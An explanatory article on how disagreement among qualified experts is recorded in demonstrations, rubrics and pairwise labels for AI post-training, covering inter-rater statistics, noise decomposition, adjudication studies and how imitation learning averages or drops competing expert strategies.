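# How Expert Disagreement Survives or Disappears in Demonstrations, Rubrics and Pairwise Labels

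## How qualified experts disagree and how training data records their judgments

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn from a very large body of general text. Developers then train them further on specially prepared material, a phase called post-training. For professional work such as diagnosis, legal advice or study design, practitioners supply part of that material. A physician may write a complete answer for the model to imitate (a demonstration), list weighted criteria for grading answers (a rubric), or choose the better of two answers (a pairwise label).

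Qualified practitioners often reach different answers to the same question. Whether a trained model reproduces their full range of opinion or only part of it depends first on what the demonstrations, rubrics and pairwise labels record, and then on how the developer checks, merges and trains on them.

### How often experts disagree

Between 2011 and 2014, 115 pathologists from eight US states each read 60 breast biopsies, one slide per case. They classified each as benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it), ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells still confined to the milk ducts) or invasive cancer. Three leading specialists had already set a reference diagnosis for each case. The 6,900 readings matched the reference 75.3% of the time. The match rate was 96% for cases with a reference diagnosis of invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, where 35% of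 readings were milder than the reference and 17% were more severe.

These figures are percentage agreement, here the share of judgments that matched a reference classification. The three specialists who set the reference, working alone, were unanimous on 75% of the cases, and they settled the others by discussion. There was no evidence that their classifications predicted patients' outcomes better than those of the 115 readers. The test probably exaggerates everyday disagreement, since the organisers deliberately included many difficult cases and the readers could not ask for more slides or a second opinion.

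Percentage agreement has a known weakness. Two people who both say "yes" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each person uses each answer:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026), two legally trained annotators read 1,015 passages from French court decisions and decided whether the court was applying a particular article of the Civil Code without naming it. Both said yes to 425 passages and both said no to 251, so they agreed on 66.6%. One annotator said yes to 50% of all passages, the other to 67%. At those rates, they would by chance both say yes to 0.50 × 0.67 of the passages and both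 say no to 0.50 × 0.33, for a total chance agreement of 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.666 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.33. The passages were deliberately hard, because the researchers kept only those that an AI model, under a strict prompt, had already classified as implicit applications of the article.

Kappa can also mislead. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators checked whether answers about European human rights cases contained particular steps of legal reasoning. They agreed 97% of the time, yet Fleiss's kappa, the version for more than two raters, was only 0.14. When nearly every item gets the same verdict, the agreement expected by chance is already close to 100%, so a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. Even a single set of readings can yield quite different figures depending on the statistic. In *Development and validation of a supervised deep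 learning algorithm*, three pathologists scored 199 lung tumour samples for a protein that guides the choice of treatment. Their agreement was 62% when all three had to concur, 75% for any two of them, and 0.61 by Fleiss's kappa.

Psychiatry has used kappa for decades because it has few laboratory tests to settle a diagnosis. Eleven academic centres in the United States and Canada tested the criteria for the DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American diagnostic manual, before it appeared in 2013. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports a pooled kappa of 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.28 for major depressive disorder. Kappas for depression ranged from 0.13 to 0.42 across four sites. On the trial's scale, 0.20 to 0.39 is "questionable". Some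 of the disagreement may arise because patients can describe themselves differently in two interviews.

Judges are unusually easy to compare because any number of them can sentence from the same file. In 1974, fifty federal judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, gave sentences for the same twenty files, all drawn from real cases. Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, found that sentences in the first case, which involved extortion, ranged from three years in prison to twenty years in prison plus a $65,000 fine. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed on whether the defendant should go to prison at all. They still disagreed on this in 12 cases after the five harshest and five mildest sentences in each case were excluded.

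These sentences were not imposed on real defendants, so the judges may have weighed them less carefully than usual. Partridge and Eldridge took this objection seriously but thought the effect was small, since experienced judges sentencing familiar kinds of offence disagreed about as much as the whole group. Having too little information about each case could also cause disagreement. In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) gave 264 federal judges across the country sixteen hypothetical cases, with only seven facts about each. They conceded that more information might have narrowed the differences, though they pointed to earlier research in which sentencing and parole officials relied on only about five factors.

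The U.S. Sentencing Commission notes that the legislative history of the Sentencing Reform Act, which led to the federal sentencing guidelines, cites the Second Circuit experiment. More recent court records also show differences between judges. TRAC, a research centre that analyses federal records, compared judges in the same courthouse and found that at half of the courthouses their median prison sentences differed by 16 months or more. Those judges sentenced different defendants, so differences in their caseloads may explain part of the gap.

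Earlier projects that gave many analysts the same dataset found large differences in their results, in fields from economics to neuroscience, but sceptics could reply that the organisers had picked contentious questions. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, addressed that objection by taking a stratified random sample of 100 published studies. They chose one claim from each study and gave it, with the original data, to at least five independent analysts, 457 people in all. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. The estimated effects agreed much less often, with only 34% falling within a narrow band around the original. In 34 of the 100 studies, all the analysts upheld the published claim.

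Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise higher were no closer to the published results. This is only weak evidence that lack of skill does not explain the spread, because few analysts rated themselves low. The true spread could well be wider than these figures, because the analysts had the original paper and because Aczel and colleagues had left out studies whose published results they could not reproduce. But some analysts may have looked for a different answer, which would have widened the measured spread.

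Experts also disagree when they judge the output of AI systems. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites the biopsy and depression figures as precedents for its findings on HealthBench, a large set of medical conversations used to evaluate models. Physicians there decide whether an answer meets a stated criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases, although the typical case had only two graders.

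For scores on a scale, researchers often report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or random scatter. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use shared instructions to score 360 AI answers to invented mental-health messages on eight factors. The intraclass correlations ran from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm. Three raters cannot represent the profession, and Jafari and colleagues claim only to show that such disagreement exists, not how common it is.

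None of these rates separates a slip from a considered difference of opinion.

### Demonstrations, pairwise labels and rubrics

Suppose a tenant asks whether she may withhold rent until the landlord repairs the heating. A lawyer who writes the full reply has produced a demonstration, which is a complete answer or course of action for a model to imitate. Developers use demonstrations mainly in supervised fine-tuning, usually the first stage of post-training, which teaches the model to produce text like the examples. Training on preferences typically comes next, as *WildTrace* (2026) describes.

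That later stage uses pairwise labels. The lawyer now reads two replies to the tenant and marks the second as better, and the label records that choice. Developers can use many such labels to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. It might score one new reply at 1.7 and another at 0.4. These scores then guide reinforcement learning, in which the main model writes answers and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and adjusts the main model to favour the chosen reply over the rejected one.

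A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer. For the tenant's question, the lawyer might give 5 points for stating the legal conditions for withholding rent, 3 for warning about eviction and 1 for plain language. A reply that meets the first and third criteria scores 6 out of 9. Developers use rubrics to assign rewards in reinforcement learning and to test finished models. The grader is usually another AI model, which checks each criterion in turn.

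Rubrics differ in how they sort criteria and in who writes them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important, optional and "pitfall", which covers common mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates criteria that software can check against a known target from those that need a reader's understanding. Experts do not always write the rubric. In the Robust Rubric Rewards system, several AI models propose criteria and a further step merges them. *Rubricon* (2026) also trains a model on generated rubrics, then measures the result with rubrics written by human experts. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) relies more directly on experts. Before training begins, the developers collect a single fixed batch of expert gradings, distil it into weighted criteria, and check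 that the rubric ranks answers as the experts did.

The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) reports that recent systems increasingly combine imitation, preference training and reinforcement learning. A single dispute among experts can therefore enter a model by more than one route. *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically. It adds that researchers have seldom been able to compare the two directly in expert fields because they lacked data in which the same experts supplied both for the same tasks.

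### A panel of ten physicians

In a hypothetical case, ten physicians see the same patient, whose symptom is probably harmless but could be an early sign of serious disease. They consider three answers: refer the patient to a specialist today (R), test first and refer if the result is positive (T), or wait a week (W). The physicians rank these answers as follows.

| Physicians | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
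|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | R | T | W |
| 4 | T | W | R |

Kendall's tau measures how alike two rankings are. It is the number of answer pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A physician from the group of six and one from the group of four agree that T beats W, but they disagree about R and T and about R and W, so their tau is (1 − 2) / 3, or −0.33. Two physicians from the same group have a tau of 1. The average over all 45 pairings of the ten physicians is 0.29.

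Suppose a developer asks one of the ten, picked at random, for a demonstration. Six times in ten the developer gets a written recommendation to refer today, and four times in ten a recommendation to test first. The text may explain the physician's reasoning at length without showing how they ranked the other two answers. Even if all ten wrote demonstrations, six would recommend R, four T and none W, although four of the physicians consider waiting better than immediate referral.

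A pairwise label holds less than that. When a physician compares R with T, the label records only "R over T" or "T over R", without reasons. In this basic form, it is also the same whether the physician found the choice nearly even or thought the losing answer dangerous. Whether the labels reveal disagreement depends on which pair the developer shows. The panel splits six to four on R against T and on R against W, but all ten choose T over W. A developer who collected only that last comparison would see no disagreement.

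For a rubric, the developer asks one physician to write criteria and weights. One of the six might give 5 points for referring the patient today and 3 for starting some investigation today, whether by test or by referral. One of the four might give 5 points for ordering a test today and 3 for making no referral without a positive result. The two rubrics score the same three answers very differently:

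| Author of the rubric | R | T | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the six | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| One of the four | 0 | 8 | 3 |

Unlike a single demonstration or pairwise label, each rubric reproduces its author's whole ranking. It also puts some of the author's reasons into words. But it adds distances between the scores, which were not in the ranking. Another of the six experts with the same order of preference could have set the weights at 4 and 3, and R would then lead T by four points instead of five.

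## Telling mistakes, inconsistency and differences in values apart

The ten physicians of the hypothetical panel had all settled on a considered answer, so their six-to-four split was a genuine difference of opinion. A developer can't assume the same of real votes. One physician may have ticked the wrong box, another may have missed a line in the notes, and a third might have chosen differently a week earlier. A fourth may fear a late diagnosis more than a needless referral. These votes all look the same in the data, so a developer who wants a model to learn the considered view but not the accidents needs some way to tell them apart.

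### Bias and the three parts of noise

In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein break variation between professional judgments into parts. They start from an equation that Kahneman, in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, calls "completely trivial" but extremely important:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error of a set of judgments. Noise is how far the judgments scatter around their average, measured as a standard deviation. Suppose four physicians put a patient's chance of having a disease at 20%, 30%, 30% and 40%, and the true chance is 20%. Their errors are 0, 10, 10 and 20 points, so the mean squared error is (0 + 100 + 100 + 400) / 4, or 150. The average estimate is 30%, so the bias is 10 points and its square is 100. The estimates lie 10, 0, 0 and 10 points from that average, so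 the squared noise is (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4, or 50. The squared bias and squared noise add up to the mean squared error, so less scatter would mean less error even if the bias stayed the same.

Unlike bias, noise can be measured without knowing the right answer, by asking several experts about the same case. This makes it useful in fields where nobody can look up the right answer. But calling variation "noise" assumes that the experts should have agreed. The book uses the word for unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be identical, and people often dispute whether two lawyers ought to recommend the same strategy.

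Noise has three parts. A level difference is a steady gap in leniency across all cases. A pattern difference depends on the case, so two people who are equally lenient on average can still disagree on a given one. Occasion noise is variation within one person. The examples in strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* are judges who differ in severity across bank robberies, insurance underwriters who price a specific policy differently, and a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

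In the following invented example, two physicians score two AI answers out of ten, and score them again a month later.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician X | 9, then 7 | 3, then 5 | 6 |
| Physician Y | 5, then 3 | 3, then 5 | 4 |

X's average is two points above Y's, which is the level difference. Averaged over the two sittings, X is four points higher on Answer 1 and no higher on Answer 2. If X were merely more generous, X would be two points higher on each, and the departure from this is the pattern difference. Every score also moved by two points between sittings, which is occasion noise. Each of the three has a variance of 1, and they add up to 3, the average variance of the scores given to one answer.

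Without the second month's scores, we couldn't tell whether X's 9 and Y's 5 reflected a lasting disagreement about Answer 1 or just day-to-day variation in their scoring. The three parts need different data. To measure a level difference, a developer needs many judgments from each expert, preferably of the same cases. Otherwise a gap may only reflect who received the harder cases, as with the judges whose sentences TRAC compared. A pattern difference shows only when the same experts judge the same cases. Measuring occasion noise requires the same expert to judge the same case at least twice, far enough apart to have forgotten the earlier verdict.

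Even with perfect data, we could sort disagreement only by how stable it is, and a stable judgment can still be wrong. A physician who learned an outdated dose will repeat it every time, so the mistake will look like a pattern difference. A grader's consistent strictness may come from a bad habit or a high standard. Occasion noise is the only type of disagreement that hardly anyone would want a model to learn.

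Older classifications deal more directly with whether a disagreement is justified. *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) describes one by Mumpower and Stewart, who trace disagreement to ideology, venality or incompetence, to gaps in information, or to different organising principles. Another, by Garbayo, separates verbal disagreement, where experts use a term differently, from legitimate disagreement, where they disagree despite having the same evidence. In practice, legitimate disagreement is what remains once competent experts have the same facts and have corrected their slips, so a single round of labels is not enough to identify it.

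### What the HealthBench judgments can separate

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to trace the 22.5% rate of disagreement in HealthBench to its sources. They analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. Each case was an AI answer paired with one of 34 criteria. Their statistical model allowed each physician and each criterion its own tendency towards "met" or "not met". Physicians' tendencies explained 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts and criteria explained 15.8%, leaving a residual of 81.8%.

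Leniency explains little of the disagreement in this dataset. When Borgohain and Mariathas dropped the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. No pair of medical specialties differed reliably. The criterion affected whether an answer passed, but explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed.

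Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the whole residual to pattern differences and occasion noise. This overstates both, because their model has no term for the case itself. The residual therefore also includes variation that the graders agree on, since some answers plainly meet a criterion and others plainly fail it.

Their figures allow a rough correction. Two graders of the same case disagree about 22% of the time. Two opposite votes, coded 1 and 0, have a variance of 0.5, and two matching votes have none, so the average variance within a case is about 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. Disagreement between graders therefore makes up about 60% of the total. Differences between cases on which the graders agree, excluding those due to the criterion, make up about 23%. By this estimate, leniency still accounts for only about 4% of the disagreement.

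The other 96% could reflect anything from careless mistakes to firmly held views. No physician graded the same case twice, and 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements are between one physician's grade and another's.

For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had separately agreed on what kind of uncertainty, if any, the conversation contained. Graders disagreed in 13.2% of the cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% of those with only genuine medical ambiguity, and 28.0% of those where more information could have reduced the uncertainty, because context was missing or the wording was unclear. Compared with cases with no uncertainty, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when more information could have helped and 1.01 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25) when there was only medical ambiguity.

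Medical ambiguity may still divide physicians, because the graders were judging whether an answer met a prewritten criterion, not choosing a treatment. Two physicians who favour different treatments can easily agree that an answer mentioned both. The uncertainty tags also explained only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so missing information is a real cause but, judging by these tags, a small one.

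### Three psychiatrists and their reasons

Leniency mattered much more among the three psychiatrists Jafari and colleagues recruited, although all three had attended a 90-minute session to align how they used the scales. Across eight factors, each scored from 1 to 5, Psychiatrist A averaged 4.19, B 3.76 and C 3.64. Their scores differed most on answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, where they were about 0.60 points from the group's average, and least on answers about attention deficit disorder, where they were 0.46 points from it.

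The widest gap was in scores for how clearly an answer stated the limits of an AI system. A averaged 3.82 and C averaged 2.13. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers.

Afterwards, Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and identified three clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the person would then seek help, and regarded a safe but cold answer as a failure. C looked for answers that considered the user's culture and circumstances. On the limits of AI, C gave high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not present itself as therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement was principled and did not come from faulty measurement.

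At first sight, this clashes with the HealthBench result, where differences between individual physicians were almost negligible. Part of the explanation is statistical. The main reliability figure for the psychiatrists was this form of the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + remaining variance)

A constant gap in leniency lowers this ICC even when the raters agree about which answers are better. If one rater scores three answers 5, 4 and 3 and another scores them 3, 2 and 1, they rank the answers identically, but the ICC is only 0.33. A version of the ICC that ignores constant gaps would be 1.

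Jafari and colleagues also measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, and found −0.203 for the factor on AI's limits. They take the negative value to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But alpha can also be negative just because one rater consistently scores lower than another, since their scores for the same answer then lie further apart than two scores drawn at random from the whole pool. With only three raters, one strict rater also strongly affects every figure. A five-point scale also leaves more room for leniency than HealthBench's choice between "met" and "not met".

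The other reason is that a principled difference need not affect anyone's average. Suppose two physicians grade 100 answers on whether the advice is appropriate. Fifty recommend immediate referral and fifty recommend a test first. One physician passes every referral and fails every test-first answer, while the other does the reverse. Each passes 50 answers, so they are equally lenient and the physician's identity explains none of the variance. Yet they disagree about all 100 answers, for reasons both could defend. In the HealthBench analysis, a conflict like this would be part of the residual, along with the slips.

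C's disclosure rule shows how the same kind of conviction can look like strictness. By C's own account, few answers contained the reminder C wanted, so the rule lowered nearly every score. If half had contained it, C would presumably have scored those high and the rest low, and the difference would have appeared in the pattern of scores. Whether a difference in values affects the overall level of scores or their pattern therefore depends partly on which cases the developer collects.

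### What interviews can establish

C's explanation deserves some weight because, unlike a vague appeal to clinical experience, it can be checked against the scores. If it is right, the few answers that contained the reminder should have high scores and the others low scores. The long run of 2s fits that pattern.

But people can find sensible reasons for scores they gave on other grounds. The interviews took place after all the ratings, and the analysis set out to explain patterns already found in the statistics. The transcript coding scheme also contrasted "safety-first" with "empowerment-focused" outlooks, so the interviewers were in a sense looking for differences in outlook.

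The scale may have caused some of the conflict too. On the factor about AI's limits, a 2 meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 required a clear statement of the AI's role. An answer with no disclaimer that stayed within its role fitted neither description. C may have scored it low because it lacked a disclaimer, while A scored it higher because it didn't overstep. A revised scale that scored disclosure and overstepping separately would show how much of the gap was about values.

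One of the arguments for C's consistency has a more serious problem. Jafari and colleagues write that C gave the highest scores for potential harm and therefore saw the answers as more dangerous and less helpful than the others did. On the printed scale, however, 5 means no foreseeable harm. If C used the scale as printed, C rated the answers safer than anyone else did. This removes evidence that a single outlook lay behind all of C's scores, though it does not refute what C said about disclosure.

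Interviews can therefore show that experts have reasons and that those reasons fit their scores. But researchers still need further judgments from the same experts to learn whether they would judge the same way next month, or would keep their views after learning a missing fact or hearing a colleague's objection.

### Asking again and supplying missing facts

The simplest test is to show experts the same case twice, but this is rare in the datasets discussed here. Jafari and colleagues had each psychiatrist rate each answer once, and they acknowledge that they could not measure self-consistency. The nearest evidence comes from pathology. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists interpreted the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, the pathologists agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

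In the biopsy study described earlier, readings of atypia matched the specialists' reference 48% of the time. That figure is not quite comparable to the 53% rate at which pathologists agreed with themselves, but pathologists who disagree with themselves so often will disagree with others even if they share every principle. Borgohain and Mariathas use the 53% figure to suggest that occasion noise might make up 20% to 40% of their residual. This is a guess by analogy, since judging whether a written answer meets a criterion is very different from reading a slide.

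Asking experts the same question again cannot reveal a misunderstanding they hold consistently. Suppose the four physicians who want to test first assume that the result will arrive this afternoon, while the six who want to refer assume that it takes two weeks. All ten may give the same answers for a year. If they then learn how long the laboratory takes, the disagreement may disappear without anyone changing their values.

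The HealthBench tags point in this direction, but the evidence is only correlational, because nobody supplied the missing context and asked the same physicians to grade again. Schaekermann and colleagues observed something related in sleep medicine, where technologists classify 30-second stretches of an overnight recording by stage of sleep. The software lets them filter and magnify the signals, so two people may see the same recording rather differently. When some members of a group had switched on a frequency filter and others had not, the odds of disagreement were about 1.7 times as high. In an early trial with three technologists, adjusting the display sometimes settled a dispute without any argument. But groups whose members viewed different numbers of signals disagreed slightly less than the rest, so sharing more information does not always mean more agreement.

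### Rechecking the reasons

A more demanding test asks people to write down a reason with each judgment and to review it later. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this with 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence of each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. These explanations are less open to suspicion of hindsight than interview answers, because the annotators wrote them while labelling.

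At least a month after four annotators had written explanations for their labels, they reviewed all 1,933 explanations without names attached and decided whether each made sense for its label. Annotators upheld 89% of their own explanations. For 83% of the explanations, at least two of the three other annotators decided that the explanation made sense.

| | Different labels across the 500 pairs | Krippendorff's alpha |
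|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 878 | 0.35 |
| After annotators rejected their own mistakes | 749 | 0.50 |
| Keeping only what most peers accepted | 642 | 0.69 |

Self-review removed 15% of the labels, and 188 of the 500 pairs had at least one label that its own annotator no longer supported. So a good deal of the apparent disagreement was error by the annotators' own judgment. Much disagreement still remained, because 749 labels were left after the review, and full agreement would have left at most 500, one per pair.

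Peer review removed 27% of the labels, but that larger figure is harder to interpret because two colleagues who reject an explanation may have spotted a mistake or outvoted a minority reading. In one pair, the first sentence put the price of newspaper preprints as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction but rejected their own explanation on review, while two others accepted it. A developer who relied on peers would keep a label that its author had withdrawn. The opposite happened often with the "neither" label, where 92 of the 153 rejected explanations still had their author's support and were rejected only by peers.

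Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these data in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, using a model that separates which label annotators believe is right from how reliably they express that belief. The main source of error depended on how the researchers defined it. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the sentence pairs varied much more than the annotators did (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When they counted only explanations that their own author later rejected, nearly all the variation was between annotators (1.19, against 0.05 for the sentence pairs). Annotations of ambiguous pairs had nine times the odds of departing from the consensus, but annotators had lower odds of later rejecting their own explanations for those pairs. The ninefold figure is partly a result of the method, because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous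 pairs from the annotations themselves.

Chew and colleagues also found that certain annotators tended to accept or reject each other's explanations more than their general strictness would predict. Different but stable readings of the sentences would produce this pattern. They consider it evidence of legitimate variation, but not proof, because two people may also agree through a shared shortcut or the same training, or because they know more than the others. In addition, 4 of the 16 pairings are annotators judging their own work, so loyalty to their own explanations could account for some of the effect.

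Three of the four annotators in *VariErr NLI* were master's students and the fourth co-wrote the paper, so its figures are little evidence of how often physicians or lawyers make mistakes. The sentence pairs also came from a collection chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets of everyday chatbot requests, in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples. Pure error accounted for less than a quarter of those disagreements. *Position* adds that written reasons help put a disagreement in context but do not fully settle whether it was a mistake.

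### Structured discussion

The most thorough test lets experts respond to one another. Schaekermann and colleagues divided 36 sleep technologists into twelve groups of three and gave each group one patient's overnight recording. Group members first worked independently. Across all the groups, they classified 10,349 stretches of sleep and were not unanimous on 4,543 (44%). They then took turns reviewing the disputed stretches. Each member saw the others' votes and reasons under pseudonyms, chose a classification, and had to cite at least one supporting rule from the professional guidelines.

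After one turn each, the groups had resolved 2,876 disputes, or 63%, and 1,667 remained. They were unanimous on 84% of all stretches, up from 56%. One participant said, "Sometimes I still disagreed. Other times I changed my perspective."

It is unclear how many of the resolved disputes were mistakes. A technologist may change a vote because a colleague pointed out a missed brain wave, or just to end the discussion. In their early face-to-face trial, Schaekermann and colleagues had seen discussions sometimes tilt towards the most dominant speaker or the one who seemed most expert. Hiding names reduces this social pressure, as it does in Delphi panels, where experts revise anonymous answers over several rounds, but it does not stop people from deferring to a majority. The unresolved disputes are just as hard to interpret, because whoever went first had no further turn to answer the later arguments,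 and another round might have settled more.

The technologists' reasons were more informative than their final votes. The best predictor of a lasting dispute was disagreement about whether a particular feature, such as slow brain waves, was present in the signal, which mattered more than differences in experience or credentials. Most of the technologists seem to have disagreed because they perceived the signal differently, not because they applied different rules or held different values.

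This limits how far a developer can apply the 63% to other professions. Sleep staging has five possible answers and a detailed rulebook, and Schaekermann and colleagues expect their method to suit such tasks better than open-ended ones such as a full differential diagnosis. Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion would help with their psychiatrists. They argue that a long enough discussion would measure conformity, and that agreement about AI's limits would require someone to give up a clinical philosophy. They may be right, but they did not test this. A discussion can also be useful without ending in agreement. If A and C had exchanged reasons and rescored the answers privately, C might have learned how A read the scale and then either relaxed the rule or kept it. Only keeping it would be good evidence of a difference in values.

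Discussion also changes the data, sometimes unevenly. In the sleep study, the share of the night classified as REM sleep, which physicians use in diagnosis and treatment, fell significantly after the reviews, with changes in individual recordings ranging from a drop of 7.5% to a rise of 1.4%. The study had no independent standard, so it is unknown whether the later figures are more accurate. A developer who keeps only the final labels would lose any chance of checking, and would also lose the arguments behind those labels, which can be valuable in themselves. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), ten non-specialist eye-care professionals received feedback on difficult cases they had labelled wrongly. Those who also read the experts' discussions understood the reasoning behind the correct diagnosis significantly better than those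 who saw only their own errors.

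## What happens when a model imitates several experts

Demonstrations may still disagree after a developer has removed the slips as well as possible. The simplest way to train on them is behaviour cloning. It treats the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer or action a probability, and adjusts the policy until it reproduces what the experts did. Whether both sides of a disagreement survive depends first on whether the actions are numbers or words, and on how complicated a set of probabilities the policy can represent.

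### Averaging two doses

Half of a group of experts start a patient on 10 mg of a drug and half on 40 mg. The simplest policy outputs one number, and training usually minimises the square of the gap between that number and the recorded dose. If the policy outputs a, its average loss is:

L(a) = ½(a − 10)² + ½(a − 40)²

The slope of this curve is (a − 10) + (a − 40), which is zero when a is 25. The clone therefore prescribes 25 mg, a dose nobody chose. Its loss at 25 mg is 225, compared with 450 at either of the doses the experts use. In general, squared error is lowest at the conditional mean, which is the average of the recorded actions across cases where the model receives the same input. More data would not help, because the doses from a thousand more experts with the same split would also average 25 mg.

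A middle dose may be harmless if the two groups differ only in how cautious they are. It is a bad choice if the first group relies on its dose being too small to need blood tests and the second relies on its dose being large enough to work at once. Either way, the output no longer shows that anyone disagreed, because experts who all chose 25 mg would have produced the same clone.

### Spreading out or settling on one strategy

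A policy can also give each action its own probability. The developer then needs to measure how far the policy's probabilities are from the experts', and the usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the experts choose action a with probability p(a) and the policy chooses it with probability q(a), then:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

This version, with the experts first, is the forward KL divergence. Swapping p and q gives the reverse. Both are zero if the policy matches the experts exactly, but minimising them leads to different approximations when the policy is too simple to do so.

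*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a racing driver who sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. The policy that imitates the driver is a bell curve of fixed width over steering angles, so it can have only one peak. Behaviour cloning puts the peak in the middle, and the car drives into the obstacle. The invented figures below compare two policies that are both too simple to match the driver.

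| | Left | Straight | Right | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert driver | 49% | 2% | 49% | | |
| Policy that spreads out | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Policy that settles on one side | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.58 | 0.63 |

Forward KL weights each action by how often the expert takes it. The policy that nearly always steers left has a high forward KL because it gives almost no probability to half of what the driver does. Reverse KL weights each action by how often the policy takes it, so the spread-out policy has a high reverse KL because it drives straight half the time, which the driver almost never does.

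Behaviour cloning minimises forward KL. Ke and colleagues recommend reverse KL instead, because in many tasks it is enough to imitate any one of the expert's strategies. In their experiments, policies trained with reverse KL settled on one strategy, while those trained with forward KL ended up between strategies, which was unsafe. Their argument is convincing for a driver who does not care which side to take, but if some physicians want to test before referring and others do not, reverse KL would discard one of the two views. Which view remains depends on how common each is and where training starts, so even the majority's view could disappear.

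Reverse KL is also harder to use in practice. It depends on the policy's own actions, so the developer has to let the policy act during training and compare its actions with the experts'. A developer can't let a policy in training treat a child on ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, so *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (2026) uses only historical records.

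### Policies that can hold several strategies

A better solution is a policy that can represent several modes, which are separate clusters of actions that experts choose in the same situation. A mixture policy does this by combining simpler policies, called components. A gating function assigns each component a probability based on the case. The policy then picks a component at random using these probabilities and samples an action from it. For example, one component could prescribe about 10 mg and another about 40 mg, each chosen half of the time.

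The components can still average the experts' actions if each one trains on everybody's demonstrations. *Information Maximizing Curriculum* (Blessing, Celik and colleagues, 2023) weights the training data separately for each component, giving more weight to the demonstrations that component already reproduces well. A component that starts slightly nearer to 40 mg will then concentrate on the 40 mg cases. Another term in the objective pushes the components to cover the whole dataset between them, so that a rare strategy is not left out.

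Treatments also unfold over time. One group of physicians might start with a low dose and raise it every week, while another starts high and lowers it. A policy that drew a new component each week could start low and then lower the dose further, which neither group would do. To prevent this, the policy needs a latent variable, a hidden code that represents the strategy and stays the same throughout treatment.

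Hsiao, Kuo and Sun (2019), in *Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors*, tested imitation learning on a simulated robot arm with four targets. During training, an encoder processes a whole demonstration and assigns it to one of four categories, without being given the demonstrator's target. The policy receives the category and the arm's current position, and learns to reproduce the demonstrated movement. After training, the developer can set the category directly. In 400 trials, plain behaviour cloning succeeded 33% of the time, and 98 of its 133 successes were on the same target. The policy that received the category succeeded 98% of the time.

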